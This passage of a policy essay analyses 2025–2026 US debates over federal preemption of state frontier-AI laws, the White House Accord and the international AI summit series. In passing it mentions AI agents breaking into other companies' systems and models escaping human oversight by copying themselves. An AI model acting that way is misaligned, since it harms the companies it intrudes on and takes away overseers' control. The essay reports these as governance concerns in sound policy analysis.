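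Critics who unite can still reach a deal with the other side. While the safety and ethics communities attack each other, companies can ignore both, and Arnold and Toner argue that this had helped lobbyists pull ahead by 2024. A united opposition could give companies that had been content to wait a reason to end the deadlock, and so give a policy broker a chance to negotiate a compromise. It could also worsen the devil shift on both sides.

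One industry executive, Mustafa Suleyman, signed the declaration after publicly asking for limits that would keep AI under human control. *British-Syrian AI boss Mustafa Suleyman calls for a 'humanist' AI* (Shehadi, 2025) identifies him as chief executive of Microsoft AI, but his signature does not bind Microsoft. Companies would find it easier to accept particular measures than the preamble, and OpenAI has already let outside organisations examine its unreleased models. Outside testing appeals to safety advocates who fear dangerous capabilities, ethics researchers who distrust companies' own reports, and companies that want customers to trust their products. These groups would still have to agree on who chooses the tester and whether a bad result stops the release.

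## Trading uniform national rules for safety duties

A company that lets outsiders test its models and promises to act on bad results will probably want something in return. In the United States, the usual offer is preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws. AI developers want one national set of rules instead of as many as fifty, safety advocates want duties that a court can enforce, and Congress could put both into a single law.

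Federal preemption can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws and lets states go further. Only a ceiling guarantees developers the same rules in every state, but it also requires safety advocates to give up the most.

### What happens without a deal

Each side will accept a deal only if it expects to do better with it than without it. The invented scores in this table, out of ten, show how much the outcome depends on what each side expects without a deal. The deal combines federal safety duties with a ceiling on state law and is always worth 6 to each side.

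| If there is no deal | Developers' score | Advocates' score | Who accepts the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress does nothing, and states keep passing a mixture of laws | 4 | 4 | Both sides |
| The president or the courts remove the state laws, and nothing replaces them | 8 | 1 | Only advocates |
| An election brings in legislators who want stricter laws | 2 | 7 | Only developers |

The terms are the same in each case, but the two sides can agree on them only in the first. Different terms might still work. After the election, for example, both sides would gain from a stricter deal worth 3 to developers and 8 to advocates.

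The two sides may also have different expectations of what will happen without a deal. If developers are counting on the courts and advocates on the next election, both will refuse, even if Congress then does nothing and each ends up with 4. The overconfidence that Leicht described in both camps could cause this.

### A ban with no duties attached

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to get preemption without offering any safety duties. Senator Ted Cruz championed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which became part of President Trump's main budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban would have covered almost any state law that limited or regulated AI, but not laws that made AI easier to use. Negotiators at one point cut the term to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Supporters then tried to add preemption to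 the annual defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

President Trump next tried to weaken the state laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. If the order had worked, developers would have had little reason to accept safety duties in exchange for preemption.

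But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued that month. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers the dispute through the next year. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify the onerous laws, but the National Law Review reported in May 2026 that this work had stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that some state AI laws were already invalid where they conflicted with federal rules. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state laws.

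The pressure may still have had some effect. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with one based mainly on notices to the public, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill on frontier developers died after the White House called it "unfixable" in a letter to the Republican leader of the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, also a Republican, later unseated a state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote.

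On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for a national AI law, arguing that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would hold back American companies. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* lists its six subjects: children; communities and small businesses; intellectual property; free speech; innovation; and preemption of state laws. Catastrophic risk was not among them, so the framework offered safety advocates little in exchange for giving up the state laws they cared about most.

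### What California and New York require

Those laws were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Both apply to developers of frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, describe the risks of each new model when they release it, and report serious safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum's comparison shows how closely a federal draft of June 2026 followed them:

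| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | June 2026 federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published plan for catastrophic risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

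Some state rules had no equivalent in the federal draft. New York requires large developers to keep the state informed about who owns them. California requires them to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally, while the draft would only have protected employees from retaliation.

A federal ceiling would end these differences, but there are few of them. A company that follows the stricter version of each rule already has something close to a national rulebook for frontier safety. Preempting these particular laws would therefore help developers more by preventing later laws than by removing current duties. Advocates, too, would mainly lose the chance to pass a better state law after the next accident.

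### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 two members of the House, the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, released a 269-page proposal that offered both halves of the bargain. The main terms of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, were these:

- States could not make or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still regulate how people use AI, and their general laws on matters such as privacy would still apply.
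- Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish a safety plan and follow it.
- The plan had to deal with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model would help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.
- Twice a year, a private auditor with a federal licence would check whether the company was following its plan and whether the plan was good enough. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff.
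- A violation could cost up to $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue as well as the federal government.
- The safety plans, the audits and the preemption would all expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, which is 73% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold but less than 4% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. The penalty would therefore deter the largest developers the least.

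The timing also favoured developers. Preemption would have taken effect immediately, but companies could have waited up to a year for their first audit. Each company would have had three years of protection from state laws in exchange for four to five audits over about two years.

An unfavorable audit would not have stopped a release either. IAPP's *A View from DC* notes that the draft relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto. An auditor who decided that a company's violation posed an imminent catastrophic risk had seven days to tell the attorney general, so the warning could have come too late.

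Courts would also have had to separate development from use. In an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a state could probably still regulate how a company offers a chatbot to the public. But if a law required the company to train or test the chatbot differently before release, a judge might decide that it regulated development.

### Who objected

Safety groups liked the duties better than the preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, calling the preemption a "generational mistake". Carson thought it would turn the states' minimum standards into a national maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the attention to catastrophic risk, but said a national standard should protect at least as much as it preempts. Congress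 could meet Steinhauser's objection by adding protections or preempting less.

Labour unions, consumer advocates and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. Some of the laws it would have overridden had little to do with catastrophes. Trahan's office named a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI content. People who valued those laws would have lost them in exchange for audits for catastrophic risk.

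In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the preemption clause to challenge many other state laws in court. Some conservatives also objected. Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The wider technology industry had a different problem with the trade: many of the state laws it dislikes concern the use of AI, which the draft left to the states. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, had just lost a fight against a broad AI law in Connecticut. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through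 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which depends on CCIA's assumption that preemption would greatly speed up the use of AI. Even if that assumption is right, a law limited to model development would bring only part of the gain.

The deal would thus have placed new duties on a few frontier developers and given most other technology companies little relief. This makes the industry less enthusiastic about it than the simple version of the deal suggests.

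### A narrower bill

Obernolte and Trahan divided the draft into separate bills and introduced the safety part on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would preempt state duties on developers in only three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children from AI and set rules for their own agencies. *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the California and New York laws and a similar one in Illinois as examples of what the preemption clause targets. But the clause covers only "new substantive obligations", and a state could argue that its existing law is not new.

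Under the July bill, the secretary of commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals only if the secretary found that the danger remained. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so deliberately could mean up to ten years in prison.

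Developers would get some protection in return. They could demand a hearing and later go to court, and no other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. A company that fears an improvised shutdown might prefer this to no law.

The bill's safety standard is itself a compromise between the camps. Private auditors, under rules from the Commerce Department, would have to judge whether a developer had reduced a model's risks enough for its expected benefits to outweigh them. Both camps can support that standard, but it doesn't specify how many cures or how much wealth would justify a given chance of disaster, so the auditors would have to decide. Bostrom's and Jones's calculations show that the answer depends heavily on whether future people count and how much extra money improves life.

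Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of auditing, praised the bill but wanted the government to be able to act before a catastrophe was imminent. This criticism is fair because officials may find it hard to prove that a danger is imminent until it is too late to do much about it.

By September the bill had still not had a hearing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hopes for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman also from California, said large developers and safety advocates already agreed on disclosure and outside audits.

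The Senate was holding its own talks on a bipartisan bill that then looked the most likely to pass that year. But the negotiators disagreed about how far it should go, and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, made her concerns public on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, expected the talks to be difficult. The two parties could agree that developers should disclose more but still disagree about what else the law should require of them.

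### After the elections

The November elections gave the advocates a better alternative to a deal. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and they will hold 30 of the 50 governorships. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with a federal floor instead of a ceiling, so more protective state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the revised bill would also require more incident reporting, as well as disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

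| | Which state laws it would override | For how long | Federal duties in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban of 2025 | Nearly all laws that restrict AI | Ten years | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing AI models | Three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits |
| July 2026 bill | Duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits and report incidents | No expiry date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders |
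| November 2026 outline | Only laws weaker than the federal one | Not yet public | More reporting, plus checks on AI that builds AI |

Under each new version, advocates would give up less and gain more. Developers may reasonably ask what they would gain from the latest one, because a floor would still leave them with different rules in different states. At a debate on 1 December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said the aim was a harmonised national approach, not preemption for its own sake, while EPIC's Butler suggested that Congress should match the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

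Butler's suggestion could give developers much of the uniformity they want, since few states would write a new law if the federal one were already strict, but developers would then have to meet that strict standard everywhere. Someone would also have to decide which state laws are more protective than the federal one. A state might demand faster reports but impose smaller fines, for example, and a company could spend years in court arguing that the state's law was weaker overall.

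Democrats still cannot set the terms alone. They need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to join them, and they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto. Developers can therefore hope to block a bill they dislike, but they would then face more state governments that want to regulate them. Both sides still have a reason to bargain, though the terms will probably be less favourable to developers than in June. A new House group on AI safety and innovation, with leaders from both parties and more than two dozen members, could broker a deal.

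### Whether an expiry date helps

An expiry date can help people who disagree about the danger support the same law, because each side may expect Congress to agree with it by the time the law expires. Someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated may expect three years without a serious incident, after which Congress will let the audits lapse. Someone who expects much more dangerous models may think Congress will want stricter rules by then.

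The June draft also had the advantage that the audits and the preemption would expire together. Advocates would then lose the audits and developers would lose their protection from state laws, so both would have a reason to support renewal. The preemption in the July bill has no expiry date, so states that came to regret it would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

But three years is a long time in this field, "a lifetime in AI," as Fiefia said at the December debate. A review in three years would not help someone who expects a disaster in two, and states could not regulate the development of models in the meantime. Three years without a disaster would not settle the argument either if models kept improving. Congress could also fail to renew the law for reasons unrelated to AI.

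A better law would make preemption depend on the safety duties. Preemption could start only once licensed auditors had begun work, and end if the government stopped enforcing the audits. An expiry date would then probably help the camps agree, as long as both think the danger will grow slowly enough to leave time for a second vote.

### The White House Accord

The White House meanwhile tried a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and release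 frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, as well as models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
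4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which could conflict with competition law. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, describe a tension between the safety benefits of cooperation among AI developers and the law's aim of keeping rivals competing. Sharing a method for testing whether a model can design a virus probably carries little legal risk, but agreeing to delay new models until they pass the test carries more, even if the motive is safety, because it restricts what customers can buy.

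The president cannot remove this risk by signing the accord, because a future administration, a state attorney general or a private company could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. The June draft would have extended that exemption to 2035, but the exemption covers only cybersecurity information, not an agreement to slow down. Testing and reporting are the safest areas for the companies to cooperate on. They have the most reason to be careful about joint delays, which many risk-focused people want more.

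The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. None of its four layers requires a company to publish bad audit results or hold back a model that fails an audit. The accord also doesn't cover developers that did not sign it, including all the Chinese ones.

Some of it may bind indirectly, because a company that claims to have an independent auditor when it has none could face a case for deceiving customers or investors. The National Law Review notes that the Federal Trade Commission already applies consumer protection law to claims about AI safety. But such a case would punish a false claim rather than a dangerous model, and a company could avoid it by promising less.

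The accord might still make a later law easier to pass. Companies that already employ auditors would lose less if the law required them, and the signatories accepted that Congress might eventually write the measures into law. But the accord could also make a law harder to pass if companies argue that voluntary audits have made one unnecessary. Until Congress acts, the main frontier safety rules that American courts can enforce are the state laws that developers wanted Congress to override.

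## Putting safety and opportunity on one international agenda

A government that fears advanced AI needs other countries to act too. But most have no frontier AI developer, and many worry more about missing the benefits than about a catastrophe. Their ministers have little reason to attend a meeting on danger alone, but a regular summit that also covers the benefits gives them a reason to come, and they then have to discuss safety as well.

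Summits work by consensus, so a declaration can contain only what the least willing government will accept. A wider agenda attracts more governments, and each can ask for softer wording. That can weaken promises to share money or computing power as easily as it weakens limits on dangerous models.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They were especially worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology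 and models that people might fail to control. The governments promised to study the risks together, write their own policies and meet again, but they set no limits.

Even this declaration covered more than safety. It welcomed policies to help developing countries build their AI capacity and advised governments to consider a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most precise safety text of the series. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) includes a statement in which ministers from 27 countries and the EU describe two kinds of severe risk. A model might help terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight, for instance by copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify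 the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. China endorsed neither this statement nor the leaders' shorter one. Separately, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to set their own thresholds.

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit. *France's AI Action Summit*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets "action" as the adoption of AI. President Macron used the occasion to announce €109 billion of investment. The final statement, quoted in ThePrint, asked for "a global reflection" on safety, sustainable development, innovation, human rights and several other subjects, but proposed no thresholds.

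The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government complained that the statement did too little to clarify global governance or address national security. Some critics suspected that Britain was really following Washington. If Britain's stated reason was sincere, the vague wording put off a government that wanted more on security and still failed to persuade one that wanted less regulation.

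India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the first in the series to be held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) covers seven subjects, including skills, science, energy efficiency and access to AI resources. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions frontier models or catastrophic harm. This time the United States and Britain both signed.

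| | Stated aim | Who endorsed it | Who did not | Safety commitments | Access commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Understand and address the risks of frontier AI | 28 countries and the EU | None of the governments present | Shared research on risks, and national policies based on them | Support for developing countries' AI capacity |
| Seoul, 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity together | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil and Ireland, which had all been at Bletchley Park | Proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the next summit, and cooperation between safety institutes | AI resources for small companies and researchers, and joint research with developing countries |
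| Paris, 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | United States, Britain | No new ones on frontier models | Narrower digital divides, and a platform for AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Share AI's benefits with all humanity | 87 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund, including the United States, China and Russia | Nigeria and Türkiye, which had been at Bletchley Park | A voluntary collection of testing tools and good practices | A voluntary charter on access to basic AI resources, and a platform for sharing successful uses |

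Counts of the signatories in Paris and New Delhi differ slightly between sources. For Paris, Olson's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* gives 60 and HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64. For New Delhi, the embassy's list has 89 names, but Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91, so one or two governments may have joined later.

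### Did the wider agenda dilute safety?

The best evidence that combining the two agendas weakened work on safety is what happened to the risk thresholds for AI. Ministers at the Seoul summit gave themselves a deadline for setting thresholds, but it passed, and the next two summit declarations neither contained any nor asked for them. Companies wrote their own thresholds, which they are also free to change.

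Safety received less attention at the Paris summit itself, as well as in its final text. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that groups working on security threats and company safety policies had to present their work in hotels around the city. A discussion of a major new scientific report on AI risks took place in a back room. The opening speaker told delegates that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction. RUSI adds that the summit did not pay much attention to present harms either, so the AI ethics community did not benefit from the AI safety community's loss.

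Countries that came for the benefits of AI did not do much better than those concerned about its risks. The New Delhi declaration promises no specific amount of money, number of chips or access to any model, and governments only "take note" of the charter for sharing AI resources. When a summit has two ambitious aims, consensus tends to leave both poor countries and cautious ones with little.

The case for the wider agenda rests mainly on who took part. Three African countries endorsed the Bletchley declaration, and twelve endorsed New Delhi's. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley Park, 26 also endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which was the first since Bletchley's to be endorsed by both the United States and China. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as widening the focus to AI's effect on development. A summit confined to frontier risk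 would probably have attracted fewer of these governments.

Access and safety are also hard to discuss separately. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. According to SecurityWeek, Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist". If a country has no frontier developer, a foreign safety measure can cut off a tool that its companies and hospitals depend on. Such a country has good reason to want a say in safety rules, and those rules will be harder to get accepted if they come from a forum that excludes it.

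The wider agenda has kept the United States and China in the same forum, but so far they have made no new safety commitments there. Both acknowledged in 2023 that AI could do catastrophic harm, and the text they both endorsed in 2026 does not mention that risk.

### Elections, hosts and accidents

Governments changed along with the agenda between 2023 and 2026. Britain hosted the first summit under a Conservative prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who had made AI safety a personal cause, and Labour took office the following July. President Trump returned to the White House three weeks before the Paris summit. His administration would probably have resisted an international agreement on severe-risk thresholds even if the summit had discussed nothing else. The New Delhi text, with its respect for "national sovereignty" and "industry-led voluntary measures", suited his administration much better.

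Each host also chose a theme that served its own interests. France wanted investment and had an ambitious AI company, Mistral, to promote. India wanted to speak for countries that use AI more than they build it. Because each host held only one summit, nobody can separate the effect of the wider agenda from the effect of the host.

At France's first meeting, in February 2025, Macron presented AI mainly as an opportunity. On 9 November 2026, after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, he hosted a second, much narrower meeting and warned of "real risks to our collective security". Because the same president hosted both, his change in emphasis is some evidence that events shape these meetings at least as much as their design does.

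The result was the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain signed it, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes badly wrong.

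These promises are more specific than anything in the New Delhi declaration, but far fewer governments made them. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan also lists the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone as participants. The Call remains open to new signatories.

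Even this small group could not agree on limits. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the text contains no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it is too weak. A crowded agenda therefore cannot be the whole reason the summits avoided limits, since governments that meet specifically to discuss safety avoid them too.

### Agreeing on what to study

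Scientists have made steadier progress by leaving policy out. The British government later told the UK Parliament that it had announced a "State of the Science" report, led by Yoshua Bengio, at Bletchley Park. This became the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and how it might cause harm, but does not recommend policies. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and the first full version came out shortly before the Paris summit, where it got little prominence. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) says that 33 governments backed the report.

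The Singapore Consensus lists what researchers should work on and divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling those systems after release. It leaves out policy research. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the first meeting, in April 2025, and commented on a draft by eight senior scientists. Contributors spoke for themselves rather than for their employers.

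At the second meeting, in May 2026, the organisers added a fourth area, societal resilience, because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) also published ten principles for managing AI agents, which include giving an agent only the access it needs and ensuring that people can interrupt it. The contributors came from 13 countries and included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, a rare mix for a policy document.

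The United Nations made the same division in August 2025. The General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence each year without prescribing policy, and a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and others to discuss what to do. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026) reports that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said there that AI governance must put people at the centre.

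Separating science from policy does not remove all the politics. When the General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. American officials said the UN was exceeding its role, an objection to who would run the science rather than to any limit on AI.

Still, people can agree on a research agenda more easily than on a limit. If two groups disagree about which danger matters most, the agenda can include both. Setting a limit usually requires one answer, and some developers will exceed the limit. Rivals also give up little by agreeing to a research agenda, and it needs no inspectors, because published research can be useful even if some participants contribute nothing.

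Bengio and colleagues want research on "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" and on clear red lines for models that could escape control. This is close to what the Seoul ministers had planned to propose by early 2025. A government that expects to need strict thresholds and one that doubts it will need any can both fund this research. They start to disagree over where to set the thresholds and what should happen to a model that exceeds them.

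Research can narrow that disagreement if it shows that one side has misjudged the danger, as the mouse experiments did for recombinant DNA. It can also become an excuse to delay action. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and call for stronger incentives and accountability. In those cases, developers lacked a reason to use the methods, which another scientific report will not give them.

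### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and lists two priorities, which are using AI for prosperity and progress for all and making sure that people can use it safely and responsibly. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can contribute at preparatory events.

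The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, a UN event that demonstrates practical uses of AI. NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* reports that Switzerland also wants to establish stable processes for international dialogue. Such processes would help with continuity, since each host has so far been free to drop what the previous one started. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

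Some Swiss politicians want more than dialogue from the Geneva AI summit. In a November 2026 column in Inside IT, *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Green member of parliament Gerhard Andrey asks for an international basis for handling extreme risks, like those for nuclear energy and large banks, and for independent testing of models. Members of every parliamentary group have backed a motion for a more ambitious summit, and the government has recommended accepting it.

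Geneva's two priorities resemble Seoul's, and they could easily lead to another declaration that offers something to every government. The earlier summits put safety and access on the same agenda without making either depend on the other. A government could endorse the New Delhi charter on AI resources without reporting any incidents, and reporting them would not improve its access. The Swiss hosts could try a modest version of the nuclear bargain. Countries that shared incident reports and accepted common tests would get computing time or early access to models from the countries that have them. Governments that declined could still sign the general declaration. The offer would need the agreement of the United States or China, since their companies control most of the computing power and the best models, and neither country has signed even the Paris Call.
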